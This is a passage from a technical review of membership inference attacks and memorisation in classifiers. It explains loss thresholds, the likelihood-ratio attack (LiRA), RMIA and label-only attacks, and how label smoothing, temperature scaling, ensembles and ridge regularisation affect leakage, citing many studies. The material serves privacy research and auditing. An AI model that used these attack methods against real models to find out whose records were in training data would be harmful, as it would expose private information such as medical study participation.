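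With 100 altered CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, this raised a proxy based on average confidence by 0.66, from 0.23 for unaltered images. It also raised the memorisation score, estimated from 100 networks, from 0.10 to 0.30. The score measured memorisation correctly, because the networks did depend on these images to learn their labels. But that dependence did not make the images valuable, since they were unusual only because someone had scrambled them. Test accuracy did not fall significantly, so a buyer would not notice the problem from the model's overall performance.

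When Do and colleagues also replaced images with pictures from a different dataset, the confidence-based proxy rose by 0.61, almost as much as it did with the pseudoinverse, but the memorisation score rose by only 0.02. The networks probably never fitted many of the replacements, which would make those images difficult without being memorised. Nudging images towards the boundary between two classes had almost no effect on the proxies.

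The pseudoinverse became less effective as the number of altered images grew. With a VGG-11 network on MNIST, it raised the memorisation score by 0.62 for 10 altered images but by only 0.20 for 1,000, presumably because altered images with the same label helped the network predict one another.

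## Inferring membership from a model's confidence

Computing a memorisation score requires knowing which examples the model trained on. In membership inference tests, the tester has to infer this, usually from the model's confidence in the correct label. Privacy researchers developed these tests as attacks, since learning that someone's record was in a medical study can reveal that they have the disease. The tests also measure memorisation, because they can only succeed if training on an example changes how the model responds to it. Their success rate shows how large and consistent that change is.

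### A game with a coin flip

Researchers usually define the problem as a game between a challenger and a tester:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a random example from the training set (a member). On tails, they draw a new example from the same distribution (a non-member).
3. The tester receives the example and its correct label, and can query the model. In most versions the tester can also draw more data from the distribution.
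4. The tester guesses how the coin landed.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the tester calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the tester wrongly calls members. The tester's advantage is the difference between them:

advantage = TPR − FPR = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0. Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so membership can't be inferred from the example alone, and any advantage has to come from the model.

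### Comparing the loss with a threshold

The simplest test classifies an example as a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom and colleagues used the model's average training loss, which developers often publish, as the threshold. They tested small image networks that overfit badly. On CIFAR-10, the test identified over 99% of members, but its precision was only 0.694, so it must also have flagged about 44% of non-members. On CIFAR-100, where the networks overfit more, it flagged about 14% of non-members.

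They also proved an exact relationship between advantage and overfitting, though for a slightly different test. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum B. The tester guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. Then

advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

This follows directly from the definition of advantage, because the probability of guessing "non-member" is, on average, the average loss divided by B.

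If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the test labels an example "member" whenever the model is right, and its advantage equals the generalisation gap. The ResNet-18 that Rahmani and colleagues trained without augmentation had a gap of 23 points, so this test would be correct about 62% of the time. We can also use 1 minus the confidence as the loss, since it lies between 0 and 1, and the advantage then equals the confidence gap.

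The theorem assumes a bounded loss, which rules out cross-entropy. It gives the advantage of only one test, which uses a randomised rule instead of a fixed threshold, so other tests may do better. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss threshold on their CIFAR-10 network, which had a gap of 8 points. The theorem's rule would have been right 54% of the time, while the loss threshold was right 60% of the time.

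Overfitting is therefore enough to make membership inference possible, but Yeom and colleagues showed that it isn't necessary. They altered a training procedure so that, for every training image, the network also learned three scrambled inputs with arbitrary labels. Both the inputs and the labels were generated from the image with secret keys, so anyone with the keys can regenerate them and check whether the network gives those labels. In the larger networks, this test had an advantage of at least 0.9, even on handwritten digits, where the generalisation gap was below 0.02. The altered training lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Ordinary developers don't train networks this way, but the experiment shows that membership inference can succeed even when the generalisation gap is small.

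### Examples that are easy for every model

The loss threshold had an accuracy of 60%, but it identified non-members more reliably than members. Carlini and colleagues found that only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test should be most certain are members, were in fact members. This is slightly worse than a coin flip. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified no members, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

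This happens because examples differ in difficulty, and the images with the lowest loss are mostly easy ones, such as photos of typical cats. A high loss is more informative, because a network that fits nearly all its training data rarely has a high loss on a member. The loss threshold therefore reaches its 60% mostly by identifying non-members.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge membership tests by their true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) instead of by accuracy. They compare two hypothetical tests. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first puts anyone's privacy at risk. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that TPR at a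 low FPR fits European data-protection law, where the standard is whether someone is reasonably likely to be able to single out an individual.

False positives matter even more when members are rare. If π is the share of members among the examples that a tester checks, the share of flagged examples that really are members is

precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

A membership inference attack with a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99% if half the examples are members, but only 46% if one in a hundred is.

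### The likelihood-ratio attack

To allow for difficulty, the tester needs to know how confident a model would be on the example anyway. Reference models, which many papers call shadow models, provide this. The tester trains them on similar data and looks at their confidence on the same example. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, compares models that trained on the example with models that did not:

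1. Draw many random halves of a dataset and train a reference model on each. With 256 models, about 128 have trained on any given example and 128 have not.
2. Record each reference model's confidence in the example's correct label and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit one normal curve to the log-odds from the models that trained on the example, and another to those from the models that didn't. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
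4. Query the model under test and convert its confidence on the example to log-odds too.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio. If it exceeds a threshold, call the example a member.

The conversion to log-odds matters because confidences cluster near 0 and 1 and losses are heavily skewed, so a normal curve fits neither well. The log-odds for a given example, however, are roughly normally distributed.

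Suppose that, for an unusual picture of a ship, the curves have means of 6 (trained on it) and 2 (not trained on it), both with a standard deviation of 1. The model under test has log-odds of 5, a confidence of 0.993. The likelihood ratio is

exp(−(5 − 6)²/2) / exp(−(5 − 2)²/2) = exp(4) ≈ 55

So a model that trained on the picture is about 55 times as likely to produce this value as one that did not. The table adds two more invented images with the same standard deviation.

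| Image | Mean log-odds if trained on | Mean log-odds if not | Observed log-odds | Observed confidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 7 | 6.8 | 7 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| Unusual ship | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.993 | 55 |
| Cat with the label "truck" | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1,800 |

A loss threshold would rank these pictures in the wrong order. The model is most confident about the typical cat, but that is almost no evidence of membership. A confidence of only 0.50 in "truck" is very strong evidence, because a model that had never trained on the picture would give the label a probability of about 0.02.

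The probability that a picture with a ratio of 55 is a member also depends on the share of candidates that are members. It is 98% if half of them are, but 36% if only one in a hundred is. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) counts an example as memorised when the logarithm of its ratio is at least 4, which is also the value for the ship.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher true positive rate than a likelihood-ratio test with the same false positive rate. LiRA approximates the likelihood-ratio test, because it uses a single number from the model instead of all its weights and assumes that number is normally distributed.

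Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier tests, using 256 reference models. One earlier test, by Sablayrolles and colleagues, also sets a separate threshold for each example, but it uses only the average losses and ignores how widely they vary.

| Test | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
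| Threshold for each example | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

Setting a separate threshold for each example lowered accuracy but identified some members with few false positives. Carlini and colleagues then added LiRA's other components one at a time on CIFAR-10. Converting to log-odds raised the true-positive rate from 1.7% to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, like those used in training, raised it to 8.4%.

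### How the two curves relate to the memorisation score

LiRA trains its reference models in the same way that Feldman and Zhang trained models to estimate memorisation scores, but on random halves of the data instead of random 70% subsets. An example's memorisation score is also the advantage of a simple membership test that guesses "member" if the model classifies the example correctly. The theorem of Yeom and colleagues is therefore nearly the same as Feldman's result that the average score is almost exactly the generalisation gap.

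An example with a high memorisation score must be vulnerable to membership inference, since even this simple test works on it, but an example with a low score can be vulnerable too. Nearly all models classify the unusual ship correctly whether or not they trained on it, because even the lower curve has only 2% of its area below log-odds of 0, where confidence is 0.5. The ship's memorisation score is therefore at most 0.02 when based on correctness, and it is about 0.15 when based on confidence. Yet a test that labels the ship a member whenever the log-odds are at least 5 would correctly identify 84% of the models that trained on it and wrongly flag only 0.13% of the others.

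The difference arises because membership inference depends on how far apart the curves are relative to their width, while the memorisation score depends on how much training changes the model's answer. Carlini and colleagues measure the separation as

d = |difference between the means| / (sum of the standard deviations)

which is 0.1 for the typical cat, 2 for the ship and 2.5 for the mislabelled cat. A small but very consistent rise in confidence can give a high d. When they added 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training set, d was close to 0 for most ordinary CIFAR-10 images, higher for correctly labelled images from another collection, and highest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels.

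*Why Train More?* (2023) describes LiRA as equivalent to estimating label memorisation with some additional hypothesis testing. This is a fair description of the models LiRA trains, and the two measurements usually agree in practice, although the ship example shows that they can differ. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) found that membership tests on CIFAR-100 were more accurate at identifying members with higher memorisation scores. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) used one set of LiRA models for both measurements and found that the groups of examples more vulnerable to LiRA also had higher memorisation scores.

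Differential privacy limits membership tests as well as memorisation scores. If training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, the true positive rate (TPR) of any test is at most exp(ε) times its false positive rate (FPR). At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, no test can identify more than about 0.27% of members. Auditors also use this bound to calculate a minimum for ε. If a test identifies 8.4% of members at that FPR, ε must be at least ln(84), or about 4.4, ignoring sampling error.

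### What averages and low false-positive rates measure

A test's accuracy and its AUC depend on all the examples, so they reflect how much training changes the model's behaviour in general. TPR at a low FPR shows whether the change is unmistakable on some examples. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks with identical generalisation gaps whose TPRs at a 0.1% FPR differed by a factor of 100. Their CIFAR-10 networks also generalised much better than their ImageNet networks but were easier to attack at a low FPR.

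The TPR of 8.4% depends on the chosen FPR, and drops to 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%. It also leaves out examples whose confidence rises by a real amount that is small compared with the variation between models. It is therefore not the share of the training set that the network memorised. We need the whole distribution of effects to find out how much of the average confidence gap comes from memorisation, and the TPR describes only the upper end of that distribution.

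The TPR also depends on the model's overconfidence. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 256 reference models, then strengthened the regularisation with more augmentation, dropout and weight decay. In a third experiment, they used a different network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Test loss divided by training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
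|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 93.6% | 6.3 points | 71 | 10.3% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 4.7 points | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Regularisation and pretraining | 97.0% | 1.7 points | 1.4 | 0.5% |

With stronger regularisation, the TPR fell by almost three quarters but the generalisation gap by only one quarter. Since the gap is approximately the average memorisation score, the networks' answers still depended on individual training images nearly as much as before. What changed most was the loss on training images, which had been close to zero. Across 41 configurations, the ratio of test loss to training loss was a good guide to LiRA's success. A low TPR may therefore mean that a model is less overconfident on its training data, and not that it has memorised much less. (A version of LiRA with a single standard deviation for all examples did somewhat better on the regularised networks,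 with TPRs of 3.5% and 0.8%.)

Jebreel and Sánchez also asked how reliable individual verdicts are. Most studies choose the threshold using the true membership labels of the model under test, which a real tester would not have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from the reference models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. Precision was 51% with the original settings, 22% with stronger regularisation, and 5% when pretraining was added as well.

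They then repeated the procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA picked out 4,833 different images in at least one repetition, but only 367 in all 12. The rankings were more stable. When they ranked all the images by the typical difference between the two groups' log-likelihood ratios, pairs of repetitions had an average rank correlation of 0.83, and most images that dropped out of the top 1% fell only a short way. LiRA is thus better at showing which kinds of images a training procedure tends to memorise than at producing a definitive list. It could still be right about each particular model, since each training run may memorise a somewhat different set.

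These studies may have a further bias, because researchers usually draw the training sets of all their models from one fixed pool of examples. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that this inflates the estimates when the sample is finite. Carlini and colleagues had found that LiRA did equally well when its reference models were trained on entirely separate data, but they did not test for this bias specifically.

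### Using fewer reference models

LiRA needs a lot of computation. Jebreel and Sánchez took about 7 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 network and 29 hours to train 256. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 64 reference models. With fewer, the TPR fell quickly, because a handful of values is too few to estimate each example's standard deviation. Using one standard deviation for all examples helps in that case.

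The tester can also save computation by using only models that did not train on the example, which can be trained before the tester knows which examples to check. The tester then calculates how likely such a model is to be at least as confident as the one under test. For the ship, this probability is 0.13%. This offline version had a TPR of 7.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% for the full test. Later studies got much weaker results from the offline version. One of them, *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023), used the original code.

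Zarifzadeh and colleagues proposed a test, RMIA, that makes up for having few reference models by using many other examples. For each example it calculates

r = confidence of the model under test / average confidence of the reference models

An example's score is the share of other examples from the population that have a lower r. For a stricter test, the tester can count only those whose r is lower by a chosen factor. If the model's confidence on the ship is 0.99 and the reference models average 0.80, r is 1.24. Whether that is high depends on the model, so the tester compares it with r for the other examples. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, using only reference models that did not train on the example.

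| Reference models | LiRA: AUC | RMIA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR | RMIA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 127 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.4% | 4.2% |

With one reference model, RMIA reaches nearly its full AUC but less than a third of its full TPR. A few models are enough to measure the average effect of training, but identifying individual members with confidence takes many. The full version of LiRA, with 254 models, had an AUC of 0.72 and a TPR of 3.4%. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a later comparison in which LiRA identified substantially more members than RMIA when it had enough reference models, so which test is stronger without a limit on computation is not settled.

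Other methods take less compute than training separate reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) describes quantile regression, which trains one small model on examples known to be non-members. The small model uses an example's content to predict a level of confidence that the model under test would exceed only, say, 1% of the time if it had not trained on that example. Each example therefore has its own threshold. In Zarifzadeh and colleagues' comparison, though, quantile regression found only 0.08% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) builds many reference models from shared components of a single larger network, then adjusts their outputs to resemble those of an independently trained model.

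Reference models also have to resemble the model under test. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested LiRA and RMIA when the tester does not know how the model was trained, what distribution its data came from or what share of the candidates are members. With no false positives allowed, LiRA identified 0.17% of CIFAR-10 members and RMIA 0.01%. The paper proposes a test that needs no reference models and instead uses the implicit bias of gradient descent, which Soudry and colleagues analysed in linear classifiers. This test did better than both LiRA and RMIA at low false-positive rates.

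Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, also avoid reference models. They query the model under test on images that resemble the example but were not in its training set, and use its log-odds on those images in place of the reference models' log-odds on the example. These images come from the test set or from a generator that makes variations of the example. They can't be too similar to the example, because a model that has memorised it will also be unusually confident on a near-copy.

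Rita and colleagues tried this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with deliberately wrong labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best version identified 85.0% of members, compared with 97.0% for offline LiRA and 23.4% for an earlier method that also uses only one model. These rates are far above 8.4% because mislabelled images are the easiest members to detect. The best version needs a copy of the model saved early in training, before it had memorised much, which a developer would have but an outsider usually would not. Rita and colleagues chose the copy and the generator settings that gave the highest success rate, so the 85.0% is somewhat optimistic.

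The method assumes that a model's confidence varies smoothly between similar images. A tester with only one model has to make some assumption of this kind, because Che and colleagues proved that queries to one released model cannot reveal the memorisation score for every possible training procedure. With reference models, the tester can avoid the assumption by directly measuring what happens without the example, but only if they can reproduce the original training closely enough.

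## High confidence without memorisation, and memorisation without high confidence

A simple linear model with far more training examples than weights is too small to store those examples, but it still has a confidence gap. The gap therefore cannot come only from storing individual examples.

### A gap in a model with 100 weights

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes that computes the log-odds of one class as a weighted sum of the input variables. Suppose it has d = 100 weights and n = 2,000 training examples. A linear classifier of this size can usually fit random labels on up to about 200 points, so it cannot memorise 2,000. Suppose also that the model is well specified, meaning that the labels follow a logistic regression with some true weights w*.

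Let ŵ be the fitted weights and H the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at w*. The gap can be derived in four steps:

1. The fitted weights minimise the training loss, so the training loss is lower at ŵ than at w* by about ½(ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*).
2. The true weights minimise the expected loss on new data, so that loss is higher at ŵ than at w* by about the same amount.
3. At w*, the two losses are equal on average, because w* does not depend on the training set. The gap at ŵ is therefore about (ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*).
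4. In a well-specified model, the errors in ŵ have a covariance of about H⁻¹/n. Each of the d dimensions then adds 1/n to the average gap.

The result is

test loss − training loss ≈ d/n

which is 0.05 nats for 100 weights and 2,000 examples. Akaike's information criterion, a standard way to choose between statistical models, corrects the training loss by this amount.

The gap comes from small effects on many examples. Training on example i lowers the loss on that example by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n, where gᵢ is the gradient of that loss. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and the true weights w* have length 1. If the true weights give an example's label a probability of 0.10, training on the example lowers its loss by about 0.2 nats, which raises the model's confidence in that label from 0.10 to about 0.12. For inputs of typical size, training on an example raises confidence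 in its label by at most about 0.04.

Leave-one-out scores count this diffuse effect as memorisation, because their average equals the gap whatever its cause. Under a narrower definition, where an example counts as memorised only if training on it raises confidence by at least 0.5, this model has memorised essentially nothing. It has fitted chance patterns in the sample as a whole, and each example contributes a little to those patterns.

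The formula does not apply to deep networks, because its derivation assumes many more examples than weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, it would give a gap of over 200 nats per image. But deep networks can presumably fit chance patterns in the same way, so some of their small increases in confidence may have little to do with storing particular images.

### Overconfidence in the same model

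Researchers often attribute overconfidence to networks that are large enough to memorise their training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that well-specified logistic regression is overconfident too. Their theorem covers normally distributed inputs and training without regularisation, with d and n growing together at a small fixed ratio. When the model gives a class a probability p above 0.5, the actual frequency of that class is lower than p by about

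C × d/n

where C is positive and depends on p and on the length of w*.

This happens because the errors in ŵ tend to make it longer than w* and turn it slightly away from the correct direction. The logits are therefore too large for the information they contain. For d = 100, n = 2,000 and true weights of length 1, the formula behind the theorem implies that predictions of 0.80 are right only about 74% of the time.

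Bai and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 pixel values, from five classes. The model was overconfident on the true labels, and more so on artificial labels they drew from the fitted model. The model was well specified for the artificial labels, so a poor match between model and data cannot explain its overconfidence on them. Bai and colleagues also showed that overconfidence is not inevitable, by constructing an alternative to the logistic function that makes predictions between 0.50 and 0.51 slightly underconfident.

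### Images that the network classifies correctly

Large networks are often very confident on images they have never trained on. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) compared members and non-members using networks that other people had trained, with correctly classified and misclassified images treated separately. To make membership inference as easy as possible, Rezaei and Liu revealed the membership of up to 80% of the images and trained classifiers on the networks' probabilities to predict the membership of the rest. Accuracy here gives members and non-members equal weight, so 50% is chance.

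| Network | Confidence gap, all images | Confidence gap, correctly classified | Attack accuracy, all images | Attack accuracy, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.052 | 0.012 | 56% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 0.440 | 0.049 | 74% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.200 | 0.053 | 67% | 61% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.074 | 0.021 | 50% | 50% |

When the CIFAR-10 DenseNet was right, its average confidence was 0.9997 on training images and 0.988 on test images. More than three quarters of its overall gap between training and test images came from the 4.5% of test images that it misclassified. The attack on this network also wrongly flagged 77% of non-members as members. Rezaei and Liu conclude that networks behave similarly on training and test images that they classify correctly.

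This similarity arises partly because the comparison includes only correctly classified examples. Suppose a network correctly classifies 98% of the pictures of hairless cats it trained on and 35% of those it did not. The comparison will include nearly all the hairless cats in the training set but exclude most of those in the test set. It therefore leaves out many of the failures that would reveal memorisation.

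The 50% result for InceptionV3 also reflects a weak attack. The network classified 88% of training images and 80% of test images correctly, so guessing "member" whenever it was correct would be 54% accurate, a baseline that Rezaei and Liu report. An attack that used the network's internal activations reached 58%.

On images that the CIFAR-100 DenseNet classified correctly, an attack based on the size of the loss gradients was 70% accurate and wrongly flagged 8% of non-members. The attack based on probabilities was 61% accurate and wrongly flagged 77% of non-members. Training had therefore left differences between members and non-members that were hard to detect from the probabilities.

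### Unrelated images and noise

Networks can also assign a high top probability to images unlike anything in their training data. The simplest test in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) classifies an image as a training member if its top probability exceeds a threshold. On a ResNet-18 trained on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images, the test flagged 92% of members but also 45% of unseen CIFAR-10 images.

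They then tried other datasets, none of which the network had trained on. Their tests wrongly flagged as training data more than a third of the images in STL-10, a collection with similar subjects, along with some photographs of house numbers and some noise made by shuffling pixels. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise dog breeds and tested it on cats. The cats wrongly flagged had an average top probability of 0.997.

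Hintersdorf and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough constant makes a test based on top probability classify it as training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is made up of linear pieces. Far from the training data, its logits typically grow in proportion to the input, and the top probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but ordinary pixel values have a maximum.

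A high top probability is therefore poor evidence that a network trained on an image. But the experiments with cats and noise do not rule out that training leaves a trace. A cat has no correct label in a dog-breed classifier, so the network's confidence, meaning the probability of the correct label, is undefined. For dogs, which do have correct labels, the threshold test still ranked a random member above a random non-member 78% of the time. A tester with reference models would probably also find other networks just as confident on the same cat, and so would not count the high probability as evidence.

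### Differences near a confidence of 1

Confidences of 0.999 and 0.99999 look almost identical, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5. A small difference in average confidence can therefore hide a large difference in the logits. Converting confidences to log-odds helps when a test compares each image with its own baseline, as LiRA does. It does not improve a test that uses one threshold for every image, because it leaves the images in the same order.

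Suppose networks trained on a certain image give its label average log-odds of 11.5, while other networks average 6.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. A threshold halfway between the two averages identifies 94% of the networks that trained on the image and wrongly flags 6% of the others, even though typical confidence differs by less than 0.001 between the groups.

*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) describes a simpler correction by Watson and colleagues, which subtracts the average confidence of reference models not trained on the image.

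Language models pose a similar problem. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the log-likelihoods of members and non-members overlap heavily. Its method is meant to amplify the difference by applying a temperature to the model's probabilities and adjusting for each text's difficulty.

Such comparisons identify only some of the members. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers and a classifier of shopping records. In the networks that generalised well, the members that their tests identified most reliably were often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify images. This fits with memorisation scores, which are high for a minority of unusual examples and low for many typical ones.

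### Label smoothing

Lowering a network's confidence does not necessarily make its training data harder to identify. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class a probability below 1 and to split the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the targets are 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each of the others. Training then doesn't keep scaling up the logits, because raising the confidence above 0.9 increases the loss.

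Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that label smoothing weakened one membership test and strengthened another. It reduced the advantage of the first test, a loss threshold, by 43%. The second test used a classifier trained to recognise members from all the network's output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, smoothing increased this test's advantage by up to 59%, from about 0.50 to 0.79. The increase was largest when smoothing reduced the generalisation gap the most.

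Kaya and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the smoothed targets. For a training image, it gives the correct class about 0.90 and each wrong class about 0.011. For an unseen image, it may also give its top class 0.90, but put 0.08 on one similar class and almost nothing on the rest. The confidence is the same, but the other probabilities show which image was in the training set. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) also found that wrong-class probabilities were more even for training images, and reports that label smoothing improved the best attacks on almost all of six datasets.

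Later experiments gave similar results. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) tested label smoothing on Texas100, a set of hospital records, and Khalil and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and the Purchase100 shopping records.

| Study | Dataset | Measure of attack success | Ordinary training | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | Dog breeds | AUC | 0.78 | 0.86 |
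| *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* | Texas100 | TPR | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Khalil and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Khalil and colleagues | Purchase100 | AUC | 0.57 | 0.59 |

In the dog-breed network, smoothing also raised test accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and made the network less overconfident on unseen images, cutting calibration error from 25% to 6%. Yet its training images were easier to identify.

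*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* proposes a stronger method that trains on much less certain labels, penalises confident predictions, and alters the model's outputs at test time. The method consistently reduced membership inference. The paper attributes the difference partly to the labels, whose entropy was on average nine times that of the smoothed labels.

### Changing only the reported probabilities

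Temperature scaling does not change a trained network's weights, so anything the network has memorised remains. A tester who knows the temperature (the number that divides the logits) and receives all the probabilities can undo the scaling exactly.

Hintersdorf and colleagues applied a temperature of 10 to their dog-breed network, far more than good calibration requires. Its calibration error rose from 25% to 51% because it was now far too uncertain. The AUC of a test based on the top probability fell from 0.78 to 0.70, while the AUC of a test based on the three highest probabilities rose slightly to 0.80. Scaling can change the AUC when there are many classes, because an image's top probability after scaling depends partly on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes, so the order of the images can change. With only two classes, scaling divides the log-odds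 by a constant, which leaves the order of the images and the AUC of both tests unchanged.

Even withholding all the probabilities does not prevent membership inference. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, altered images slightly and checked whether the predicted label changed. The label tends to change less often for training images, and this test was as effective as those that use confidence. Of the defences they tested, only differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, meaningfully reduced the leakage of membership information.

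Kaya and colleagues measured how far they had to alter an image before the network classified it with high confidence. This distance still differed between training and test images in networks where the two earlier membership tests had failed completely. The difference disappeared as they strengthened differential privacy. A network may therefore still have memorised training data even if it has low confidence on training images or a particular membership test fails.

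Combining several networks can change leakage in either direction without retraining any of them. Suppose ten networks each give their top class a probability of 0.99, on both a training image and a test image. On the training image, all ten predict the correct class, so averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble a top probability of 0.99. On the test image, seven predict the correct class and three predict various others, so the ensemble's top probability is only about 0.69.

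An ensemble's confidence gap is the average of its members' gaps, so averaging does not widen the gap. It makes membership easier to infer by revealing how far the networks agree. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu found that averaging improved both accuracy and membership inference across many datasets. They then replaced the average with the probability from the most confident network among those that agreed with the ensemble's answer. In the invented example, this would be 0.99 for both images. In their experiments, this method kept accuracy similar and often reduced the attacks to about chance, though the individual networks had memorised just as much as before.

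### Ridge regularisation

Ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, can increase leakage even though it discourages the model from fitting each training point exactly. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Parameters or Privacy* for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Their result is for normally distributed data and overparameterised models, which have more weights than training examples. It assumes that the tester sees an input and the model's prediction, but not the true value.

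Without a penalty, this model reproduces every training value exactly, including its noise. Its predictions on members therefore vary as much as the true values. On unseen inputs, a heavily overparameterised model's predictions are closer to zero. Both sets of predictions average zero, so the best test is to label an input a member when its prediction is far from zero.

Ridge regularisation shrinks predictions on both training examples and unseen inputs, but in heavily overparameterised models it shrinks those on unseen inputs by a larger proportion. The tester knows the training procedure and the strength of the penalty, so only the ratio between the two variances matters. For example, if a model has ten times as many weights as training examples, uses all the input variables, and half the variation in the true values is noise, then without a penalty its predictions on training examples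 have about 9.5 times the variance of those on unseen inputs. As the penalty grows without limit, all the predictions shrink towards zero, but the ratio rises towards 11.5 and the best test's advantage in identifying training examples rises from 0.49 to 0.53.

The theorem depends on the tester not knowing the true value. A tester who knew it could identify every training example of the unpenalised model by its zero error, and a penalty could not make them easier to identify. In classifiers, strong L2 regularisation has usually reduced leakage, but it has often lowered accuracy too. In the dog-breed network of Hintersdorf and colleagues, it lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.62, but training accuracy fell from 98% to 74% and test accuracy from 60% to 48%.

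Milder penalties have had mixed effects. Kaya and colleagues found that weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty, could increase the advantage of the test based on all the probabilities by up to 35%. Khalil and colleagues found that a mild penalty on Purchase100 reduced the AUC from 0.57 to 0.53 and raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 89.3%.

### Calibration and leakage

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that calibration trades off against privacy, because a network that is less confident on unseen images makes its training images stand out. Their label-smoothing results fit this explanation, but some of their other results do not. They calibrated the dog-breed network with a Laplace approximation, which allows for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. This reduced calibration error from 25% to 6%, about as much as label smoothing did, but the AUC of the threshold test stayed at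 0.78. L2 regularisation improved both calibration and privacy.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They derive upper limits on LiRA's advantage, assuming that the networks' probabilities follow Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities. These limits rise with overconfidence and fall when the labels are less predictable or the networks' outputs vary more from one training set to another.

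The two papers measure overconfidence on different examples. Hintersdorf and colleagues measure it on unseen images, while Zhu and colleagues define it as

(average confidence when trained on the example − true probability of the label) / true probability of the label

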